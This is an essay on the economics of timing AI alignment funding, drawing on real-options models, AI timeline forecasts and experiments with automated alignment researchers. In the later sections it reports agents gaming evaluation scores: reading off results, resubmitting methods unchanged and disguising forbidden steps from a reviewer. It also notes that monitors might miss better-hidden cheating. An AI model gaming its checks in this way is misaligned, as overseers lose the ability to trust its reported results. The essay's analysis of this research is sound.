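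The model also depends on somebody pausing and then acting on the test results. Bostrom says the value of testing depends crucially on this. He puts the leading developer's current lead at a small number of months, which might cover Phase 2a but not the year or so of Phase 2b. Some pauses also come too early to be useful. Anthropic's delay of its next model comes before pretraining, when there is no new model to study. A funder who saves for the windfall is betting that a company or government will hold the system back long enough for the money to be used.

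### Two kinds of uncertainty

We learn different things by waiting and by doing research. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) describes two kinds of uncertainty in large projects whose final cost is hard to predict, such as nuclear power plants. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and it goes away only as the work proceeds. Input cost uncertainty is about the price of labour and materials, and about whether new regulations will require more of them. Prices and regulations change whether or not anybody is building.

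Pindyck gives an example of each, ignoring interest:

- A project has a first phase that costs 1. There is an even chance that this finishes the job and an even chance that it needs a second phase costing 4. The completed project is worth 2.8. Its expected cost is 3, so the NPV rule rejects it. But the firm can pay for the first phase and stop if it needs the second, which is worth −1 + ½ × 2.8 = 0.4.
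- Another project costs 3 today, and next year it will cost either 2 or 4, with equal chances. It is worth 3.2. The NPV of building today is 0.2, so the NPV rule accepts it. But waiting and building only if the cost falls is worth ½ × (3.2 − 2) = 0.6.

Both projects have an expected cost of 3. The firm should start the one that the NPV rule rejects as too expensive and delay the one that the rule accepts as worthwhile.

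His full model follows K, the expected cost of finishing the project, as the firm spends money at rate s:

dK = −s dt + a√(sK) dz + bK dw

The first term is ordinary progress, since spending reduces the amount left to spend. The other two are random shocks, driven by the independent sources of chance dz and dw. Technical uncertainty is measured by a, and input cost uncertainty by b. If the firm spends nothing, s is zero and the first two terms vanish, so the firm learns nothing about how difficult the project is, though prices still change through the third term.

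The best policy is to invest while K is below a critical value. Technical uncertainty raises that value, because investing yields information as well as progress. Input cost uncertainty lowers it, because costs might fall while the firm waits. The published version, *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1993), applies the model to decisions in the 1980s about whether to start or continue building a nuclear plant. At the time, utilities faced engineering problems that only construction could settle and regulations that might change before the plant was finished.

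#### Sorting the unknowns of alignment

Alignment research involves both kinds of uncertainty too.

| Unknown | How a funder finds out | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of stronger systems | Companies build them | Waiting, if the research suits only one design |
| Difficulty of the problem | Researchers try to solve it | Starting |
| Whether a feared failure appears at all | Companies train stronger models and researchers test them | Regular testing, with larger commitments later |
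| Price of research labour | Salaries change and AI tools improve | Waiting, if the price might fall |

Uncertainty about architecture is the clearest reason to wait. Alignment researchers do not decide how companies will build their next systems, and they will find out whether or not they do research now. A method that depends on one kind of network could become useless if companies switch to another. This uncertainty matters much less for a general theory of how supervision fails, or for training people who can move between methods.

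The clearest reason to start research is to learn how difficult the problem is. Resolution will not find out whether it can prove its asymptotic guarantees just by waiting. If a funder waits a year and nobody tries, it will have the same estimate of the difficulty and one year less to act on it. The funder might learn from research that somebody else pays for, but the field would still have to do that research.

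We need both waiting and research to learn whether a failure will appear at all. The answer partly depends on models that do not exist yet, and somebody has to design tests that could detect the failure. If models never begin to scheme in ways that matter, elaborate defences against scheming are a waste of money. The cheapest sensible policy is to keep testing each generation of models and to delay the expensive defences until the results justify them, but this policy fails if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe.

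In Pindyck's second example, waiting helps a firm even though the average future cost equals the present cost, because the firm can decline to build if the cost rises. An alignment funder would gain from waiting in the same way when salaries or computing costs are uncertain, and would gain more if AI researchers made later work much cheaper.

Bostrom's windfall fits neither of Pindyck's types. Only research on the decisive system would produce the information, so waiting is not enough, but the research cannot begin until a company has built that system. Saving money for that research makes sense only if there will also be people who know how to use the money.

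### Paying for a test

Suppose that solving an alignment problem would be worth 100. A test costing 10 would show how difficult the rest of the work is. There is a 30% chance that the rest costs 40 and a 70% chance that it costs 200. Ignoring interest, a funder has three plans:

- **Commit to the whole project.** The expected cost of the rest is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 200 = 152, so the plan is worth 100 − 10 − 152 = −62.
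- **Pay for the test and stop if the news is bad.** The funder always pays 10 and has a 30% chance of gaining 100 − 40 = 60. The plan is worth −10 + 0.3 × 60 = 8.
- **Wait for the same information to arrive free.** The plan is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18.

The test is a good investment even though the project as a whole is a bad one. With the other numbers unchanged, the test would remain worth buying at any chance of the cheap outcome above one in six, or at any price below 18.

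Waiting is better by 10, the price of the test, but only if the information comes free. If the uncertainty is technical, a funder who waits a year will face the same choice with the same odds. Even with free information, paying for the test now would be better than waiting if the delay reduced the value of a solution by more than a third.

The value of the test also depends on its accuracy. Suppose it always gives the right result for an easy problem but sometimes classifies a hard one as easy, and the funder then spends the full 200. Each such error loses 100. If the test misclassifies more than about 11% of hard problems, its expected value is negative. The same limit applies if the test is accurate but the funder sometimes spends the 200 even when the result shows that the problem is hard.

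This calculation is a small version of a model that Roberts and Weitzman published in 1981. In Pindyck's account of their work, a firm pays for a project in stages and can stop at any point. Each stage reduces both the expected cost of finishing and the uncertainty about that cost. Roberts and Weitzman showed that it can be worth paying for the early stages even if the NPV of the entire project is negative. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin used the model to evaluate demonstration plants for synthetic fuel, and found that the value of learning about costs could justify building them.

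Demonstration plants are a useful comparison for alignment because they were expensive and might have shown that the technology was not worth pursuing. A trial of debate with strong models and expert judges could serve a similar purpose if it were large enough for a failure to change the funder's mind. A cheap experiment would be like the inaccurate test if everybody could explain away its failure.

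Pindyck also describes work by MacKie-Mason, who extended the Roberts and Weitzman model to investors and managers with different interests and information. In that model, firms abandon too many projects. Adner and Levinthal describe the opposite danger, continuing too long, and alignment funders could face both. A theory group knows more than its funder about whether a disappointing year was a real setback. A funder that trusts the group too much will keep funding a hopeless programme, but one that is too sceptical may end a promising programme just before it succeeds.

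#### The side effects of research

The price of a test may include more than money, because research on current systems can also make AI more capable and bring the danger closer. A commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* estimates this cost by multiplying three numbers:

- Safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers.
- Their work speeds up AI capabilities about a tenth as much as working on capabilities directly would.
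- Speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good.

The product is between 1% and 10% of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, the commenter settles on about 1%, which would hardly affect the choice between waiting and testing. But the commenter thinks many safety researchers would put the second number at around 100%, or higher for good alignment work. At 100%, the harm would be between 10% and 100% of the benefit, and some early research would do more harm than good. The result depends on the project, because a study that shows how to make models better at long tasks has a larger side effect than one that measures how often they lie.

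#### Trials that build ability

A small early project can be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about how difficult the problem is. In Tewari's model of companies adopting AI, a company runs a trial to get better at using AI later. The yearly benefit from AI is the company's ability multiplied by the quality of the available AI. Full adoption costs 2 and the company's ability starts at 0.8, so a company that only waits should not adopt until AI quality reaches 2.5. A trial costing 0.12 raises its ability to 1.2. This lowers the required quality to 1.67, so the company can benefit from adoption in many more possible futures.

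If expected future quality is 1.8, the trial is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014. If expected quality is 2.4, the trial is worth 0.726 and waiting is worth 0.160, so faster progress strengthens the case for a trial. At an expected quality of 1.8, adopting at once is worth −0.098 if the early system captures only a fifth of later improvements. If it captures four fifths, adopting at once is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. More uncertainty about future quality raises the value of both waiting and the trial. It doesn't change the value of adopting at once, because a company that has already paid for full adoption can't use what it learns later to avoid the cost.

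Tewari chose illustrative numbers rather than estimating them from real companies. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the firm's investments. Tewari also assumes that a company knows in advance how much it will learn. An alignment funder does not know this, although the model would undervalue a trial that also showed whether the idea was viable.

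Tewari's condition for a good trial, that the ability gained must remain useful when the model changes, also applies to small research grants. A company may learn little it can use a year later from a pilot built around one model's current interface. Similarly, a grant to fine-tune a supervision method for this year's leading model may produce little of lasting use once another model replaces it. If the researchers instead learn how to recognise when a supervisor has been fooled, they may be able to use that skill on the next model, whatever its architecture.

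## How urgent is the work if nobody knows the deadline?

A funder who saves money for better research later can use it only if the stronger system has not arrived by then. Suppose a unit of effort will be worth g times as much next year as it is today, because researchers will have better tools, a clearer view of the problem, or simply more money after interest. Let h be the arrival risk, the chance that the system arrives before the funder has used the savings. Acting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth (1 − h) × g, so the funder should wait only if

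(1 − h) × g > 1.

Waiting a year is justified only if the arrival risk is below the break-even level. That level is 50% if effort doubles in value over the year, about 17% if it gains 20%, and 4.8% if savings just earn 5% interest.

The tenfold differences that Ord and Christiano suggested are weaker reasons to wait than they look, because neither expected such a gain within a year. A tenfold gain spread evenly over ten years is about 26% a year, and a yearly arrival risk of 21% cancels it. If the same gain comes over three years, it is about 115% a year, and the break-even risk rises to 54%. But people who expect research to improve that quickly usually do so because they think powerful systems are close, which raises h as well as g.

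The rule treats saved money as worthless once the system has arrived. This undervalues the money if a company or government then pauses, as in Bostrom's model, and researchers can still use it. With g at 1.2 and h at 30%, waiting is worth 0.84 times as much as spending now under the simple rule. Waiting would break even if money spent after arrival achieved a little over half of what it could achieve today.

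### Projects that take years

Delay is worse for a slow project than for a fast one if the system is certain to arrive by some date. Suppose the system is equally likely to arrive in each of the next five years, and research is useful only if it finishes before the year of arrival.

| Time the project takes | Useful if started now | Useful if started next year | Gain needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
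| Almost none | 5 cases in 5 | 4 in 5 | 1.25 times |
| 2 years | 3 in 5 | 2 in 5 | 1.5 times |
| 3 years | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 2 times |
| 4 years | 1 in 5 | None | No gain is enough |

The four-year project will probably finish too late even if it starts today, so it may not be worth funding. But if it is worth funding, the funder has to start it now. This result depends on the yearly risk rising as the last possible date approaches. If the yearly risk stayed the same forever, long projects would still be less likely to finish in time, but a year's delay would reduce every project's value by the same fraction.

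Waiting for the deadline to become clearer helps a funder only if the news comes early enough. A three-year project needs three years' warning, and more if its steps must be done in sequence and extra staff cannot speed them up.

Economists have studied the same problem in factories and power stations that take years to build. In the standard theory, more uncertainty makes investors wait longer. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in *Investment Lags* (1996) that a long delay between investing and earning can weaken or reverse this effect. Suppose a factory takes a year to build and will be useful for only one season next year, when running it will cost 100. Sales that season will be either 160 or 40, with equal chances. The owner would run the factory only if sales were high, so her expected profit from running it is 30, less than the 40 it costs to build, and she should not build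 it. Now suppose sales will be either 200 or 0. The average is still 100, but the expected profit rises to 50, so she should build. She cannot wait to learn what sales will be, because it would then be too late to have the factory ready.

Uncertainty favours building the factory because the owner can leave it idle if sales are poor. The same reasoning applies to some preparatory alignment work. Developers could leave a method for supervising superintelligence unused if they did not need it, but they could not invent one at short notice. The argument is weaker if nobody would shut a programme down once it had lost its purpose.

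Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and high uncertainty discourages it. The range of uncertainty that encourages investment widens as the lag grows. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that if the lag exceeds a threshold and the discount rate is zero, the investor should act exactly as they would without uncertainty. Lags can therefore remove the reward for waiting, but they do not make every uncertain project urgent.

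The kind of uncertainty also affects when to invest. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1994) found that uncertainty about prices slows investment, while uncertainty about taxes speeds it up. Prices drift a little every day, but tax rates stay the same for years and then jump, so a firm that thinks a tax break may end without notice has a reason to build while it lasts. The arrival of a decisive AI system would be a similar jump, because it could quickly end the chance to prepare.

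Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, either. Jeon and Nishihara's *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build* builds on a proof that uncertainty about a project's building time always brings investment forward. Discounting helps explain this, because finishing a year early gains more than finishing a year late loses. If the future AI system has a constant 25% chance of arriving each year, a project certain to take two years has a 56% chance of finishing in time, while one equally likely to take one year or three has a 59% chance. With a fixed deadline in two years, however, the same uncertainty would cut the chance from 100% to 50%. An alignment funder should therefore not be much reassured by the possibility that research will go faster than planned.

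All but one of these models assume that the investor knows the odds. In *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, Delaney considers investors who don't know the odds and dislike that. She finds that a lag can reverse the usual effect of their ignorance on the threshold for investing. Alignment funders don't know the odds either, so the economics of lags gives them a reason to examine slow projects closely, but not a rule for when to start them.

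### The extra weight of early arrival

The simple break-even rule treats a unit of work as equally valuable no matter when the system arrives. Ord credited Cotton-Barratt with the argument that work is worth more if the system arrives early, because fewer people will have had time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt (2015) quantifies this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

He divided the future in two. In the early scenario (S), roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, which meant by 2035. In the late scenario (L), it would arrive 20 to 70 years from then. His first model compares the value of a little extra work on each:

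v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

- v is the value of the extra work.
- p is the chance that the scenario happens.
- n is how relevant work done today would be to it. Ord's nearsightedness lowers n more for the late scenario.
- r is the total amount of relevant work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution.

Dividing by r follows from not knowing how hard the problem is. If it might need anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, doubling the total from 100 to 200 adds about as much to the chance of success as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year therefore adds about ten times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 1,000.

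The first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much others do later. The second assumes that total work grows exponentially and that raising it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher for good. With exponential growth, the benefit of that 1% does not depend on when the system arrives. The comparison therefore depends on how much effort it takes to add 1%, which is less for a problem that has received little work so far. The last ratio in the formula becomes the work already done on the late problem divided by the work already done on the early one, and n no longer appears.

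Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Eight people estimated the first ratio and five estimated each of the others.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early problem, compared with the late one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
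| Total work the late problem will receive, compared with the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the late problem, compared with the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

The first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one, even though the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours the late scenario. He built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs were too uncertain to narrow the answer much further. The first model gives 0.12 with everybody's lowest numbers and 153 with everybody's highest.

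These inputs are now out of date, especially the odds. If early and late arrival were equally likely and nothing else changed, the ratios would be 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and 1 × 3 = 3, and both models would favour early scenarios. But the amount of work done on each problem has probably changed too. Many alignment researchers now study systems like today's and expect stronger ones soon, so the early problem may have received more work than the late one. In that case the 3 in the second calculation becomes a number below 1, and the second model favours late scenarios again. The first model's result is harder to reverse, because at equal odds it favours early scenarios as long as the late problem will eventually receive at least two thirds as much work as the early one.

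The same argument raises the bar for saving money. Suppose effort spent now is worth w if the system arrives within the year and 1 if it arrives later. Acting now is then worth h × w + (1 − h), and the funder should wait only if

g > 1 + w × h/(1 − h).

With an arrival risk of 20% and w equal to 1, the original rule applies, and effort has to gain 25% in value in one year to justify waiting. It has to gain 75% if w is 3 and 250% if w is 10. A high w applies only to work that somebody can finish before an early arrival, such as improving an existing method.

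### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring AI so good at research that a leading company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

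Other forecasters expect a much later date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median AGI date of 2050 from the LEAP panel, a group of experts and successful forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years. Commenting on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years at 50%.

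Each of these forecasts implies an arrival risk for the coming year. The table assumes the risk is constant over each forecast's period.

| Forecast | Arrival risk per year | Gain in a year needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% | 54–186% |
| Greenblatt: 50% within five years | 13% | 15% |
| Ord: 20% within five years | 4% | 5% |
| LEAP panel: 50% by 2050 | 3% | 3% |

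The forecasts concern different milestones, so the table somewhat exaggerates their disagreement. The choice of forecast still has a large effect on the case for waiting. A funder who accepts Ord's numbers could almost justify waiting by the interest alone, while one who accepts November's would need research to become at least 50% more valuable within a year.

A funder who can't tell which forecast is right should average the risks. Equal confidence in a 50% risk and a 4% risk gives 27%, so effort must gain about 37% in value to justify waiting. If the year passes without an arrival, the 4% forecast becomes more credible, and on the same assumptions the risk for the following year falls to about 20%. If nothing has happened by 2028, the case for saving will therefore be stronger than it is now. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a separate reason to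 expect the risk to fall eventually. By 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer expand its computing by taking chips from other uses, so progress may slow.

#### The record so far

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader promised a result in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

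The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September 2026.

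Forecasters have not always done so badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering and fairly close on two others, but they underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Aggressive forecasts can overestimate progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, AI 2027, which had described superintelligence arriving during 2027. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%.

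This record justifies raising the estimate of the arrival risk, but by less than the mathematics results suggest. Most of the scored questions were about benchmarks and revenue. As Todd notes, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Wiblin also found in July that models were still poor at messy work such as running a small business, and nobody knows how good at such work AI would have to be to take over AI research. If it would have to be very good, models could keep exceeding benchmark forecasts for years before the system that matters arrives.

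Forecasts also change faster than a research programme can. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes, and the group felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, the METR estimate surprised them. A funder who tied a three-year programme to this group's latest median would have had to replan it twice in 2026.

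### Planning for many dates at once

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends planning for the whole range of plausible dates, because well-informed people disagree and most of them are individually very unsure. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, was very unsure. In the distribution of his that Ord discusses, which predates the November update, the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but the chance of it happening by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and there was a one in ten chance that it would take more than 25 years.

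Ord warns against using this uncertainty to justify picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the experts agree, because they probably won't until the system is almost here. He thinks governments should prepare much more for early arrival.

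He gives different advice to people who already work on AI risk. He suspects that they neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. Writing a book and waiting for it to have an effect takes about five years, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first. That chance reduces the book's value by 20%, but a good long project can easily beat the next best option by enough to make up for that loss. He guesses that somebody whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time.

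The calculation is only as reliable as the one-in-five figure. On Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, a five-year project that started in 2026 would have less than an even chance of finishing in time, and on November's forecasts the chance would be lower still. A system that arrives later is also harder to predict. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, so a system that arrives in 2035 could differ from today's by as much. This again favours general skills over work tied to current models.

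Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He considers early scenarios more dangerous and more neglected, and finds it easier to design work for a world that has changed less. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be fairly useful if the system comes late, while work aimed at late arrival tends to help less in the opposite case.

This asymmetry favours work aimed at early arrival, but not always by enough to make it the better choice. Suppose, for illustration, that early-focused work is worth 1 if the system comes early and 0.6 if it comes late, while late-focused work is worth 0.2 if the system comes early. If both are equally likely, late-focused work is the better choice only if it is worth more than 1.4 when the system comes late. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, that threshold falls to 0.8. Ord can therefore accept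 the asymmetry and still favour many long projects, because he thinks that early arrival is less likely and that long projects can grow enough to be worth several times more. Nobody has measured how useful either kind of work would be in the other scenario, so the numbers could be quite different for theory and for experiments.

Long projects have an advantage when they can grow, which also explains why researchers and funders might aim at different dates. In a note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor advise people who can work directly on preventing an AI takeover to give extra weight to early arrival, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035. If the system arrives by the end of 2027, experienced people will be scarce, and it will be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in time. With eight more years, funders could support new organisations and train staff. They might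 also be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers if AI stays near human level for long enough. For work on making the future better once humanity has avoided a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively suggest 2045, because a takeover seems less likely if the system arrives that late, and the work has value only if there isn't one.

Forethought also notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If saved resources grew at that rate and waiting brought no other benefit, the break-even arrival risk would be between 9% and 20%. Ord's forecast is well below that range, Greenblatt's is inside it, and November's is far above it. A funder's estimate of the risk over the next year or two can therefore matter more than whether the median date is 2035 or 2045.

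A funder who targets 2035 cannot wait until the 2030s, because building a research field that takes eight years to develop has to begin almost at once, even if the first grants are small. No single organisation has to prepare for every date, though. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord said he would rather have people specialise, with some preparing for next year and others for after 2040, as long as they do not all make the same bet.

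## Will AI researchers make later work cheaper?

Waiting makes sense only if the same effort will achieve enough more later to outweigh the arrival risk, and AI is the best reason to expect a large gain. If AI systems will soon do alignment research for a small fraction of what people charge, a funder who hires people today is paying too much. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimated that an AI research agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for its experiments. They paid experienced human researchers $150 an hour. At those prices, $1 million buys about 6,700 hours of human work or 250,000 hours of AI work. If an hour of AI work were as useful as an hour of human work, and the agents could not be bought until next year, waiting would be the better choice at any arrival risk below 97%.

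But the agents are already available, so the price gap is a reason to buy their work now for research they can do today. Saving makes sense for research that AI can't do yet but soon will, or if the price is about to fall much further, like the input costs in Pindyck's model. Two experiments at Anthropic give some idea of what AI can already do.

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap the stronger model recovered, from 0% if it did no better than its teacher to 100% if it did as well as it would have by learning from correct answers.

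Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could run code and submit ideas to a server for scoring, and they shared their findings on a forum. Each began from a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing the weight of the training examples, but otherwise chose its own ideas and experiments. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000, including model training, or $22 per agent per hour.

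That hourly rate makes the saving look larger than it was. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, excluding computing costs. Anthropic therefore spent a similar amount and got a far better result.

The agents' success also depended on how people set them up. When they weren't given separate starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had. A fixed workflow made their results much worse, because they did better when they could try ideas in small tests before running larger experiments.

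The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the methods did not always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, though 47% was still twice the human result. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The trial may have been too limited, since it tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also notes that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. A funder should therefore compare the price of results that transfer, because $18,000 is a lot to pay for a method that works only on two small models.

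Some agents also tried to game the score. One agent working on a math task found that the most common answer was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another, working on a coding task, ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

### Ten kinds of failure

The August study tested transfer more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing harm). For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any result, train a small model for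 about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score.

The researchers made the score hard to game. An agent had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and they hid another benchmark from it to check whether the improvement generalised. A monitor rejected methods that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used test data. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

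The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For deception, they closed 82%. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In separate week-long runs, agents working directly on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters reduced all ten failures together.

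Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study therefore shows that a cheap search can beat a single expert proposal, but not how well the same experts would have done with as many attempts.

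In the test closest to how a company might use this research, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's summary of the study calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison covers only the ten failures measured in the study. The 65% is also the best of many attempts, scored on the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, so it is probably a little high. And because the two models are so close in ability, the result is only weak evidence about whether an AI could align a far more capable successor.

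A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent made training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden step from the reviewer. The study reports no methods from these attempts. But the agents made little effort to avoid detection and often wrote their plans down in their reasoning, so agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might be more difficult to catch.

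The study's other limits matter more to a funder. The study covers only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### AI's share of research at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI research AI does. The company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task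 from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

These ratings come from the same family of models whose contribution they measure, and they measure a share of tasks rather than a gain in speed. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Redwood interprets Anthropic's own estimate as closer to 40 times. On either figure, progress speeds up much less than labour does.

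A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if half of a programmer's time goes to work other than coding, and the code is useless without that work, even instant coding can at most double the programmer's output.

Outsiders cannot easily determine how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study this, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. A funder predicting the price of research done by AI therefore has to rely partly on figures from the companies that sell the AI.

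### When proofs become cheap

AI has reduced the effort of research more in mathematics than in any other field. By early August, an OpenAI model had solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (Aaronson, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*). One concerned games in which the players share quantum states, a subject Yuen spent a couple of years on in graduate school (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). Later that month, Schneier still considered AI models nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians (*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

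Some alignment theorists hope to prove that a training procedure is safe, and AI that proves theorems quickly could change the value of their time. Suppose a theorist needs three months to formulate a question and nine months to prove the answer. If AI finds the proof in a week, she can produce almost four results a year instead of one. Saving a month on the formulation would then shorten each project by nearly a third, up from about 8%. Value would shift from skill at proving things by hand to skill at stating the right problem.

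Alignment theory is also most likely to go wrong when researchers state the problem. A computer can check that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe how companies train models. The famous proofs of 2026 are weak evidence that AI can do this part of the work, because people had stated most of those problems precisely long before, as with the Riemann hypothesis in 1859.

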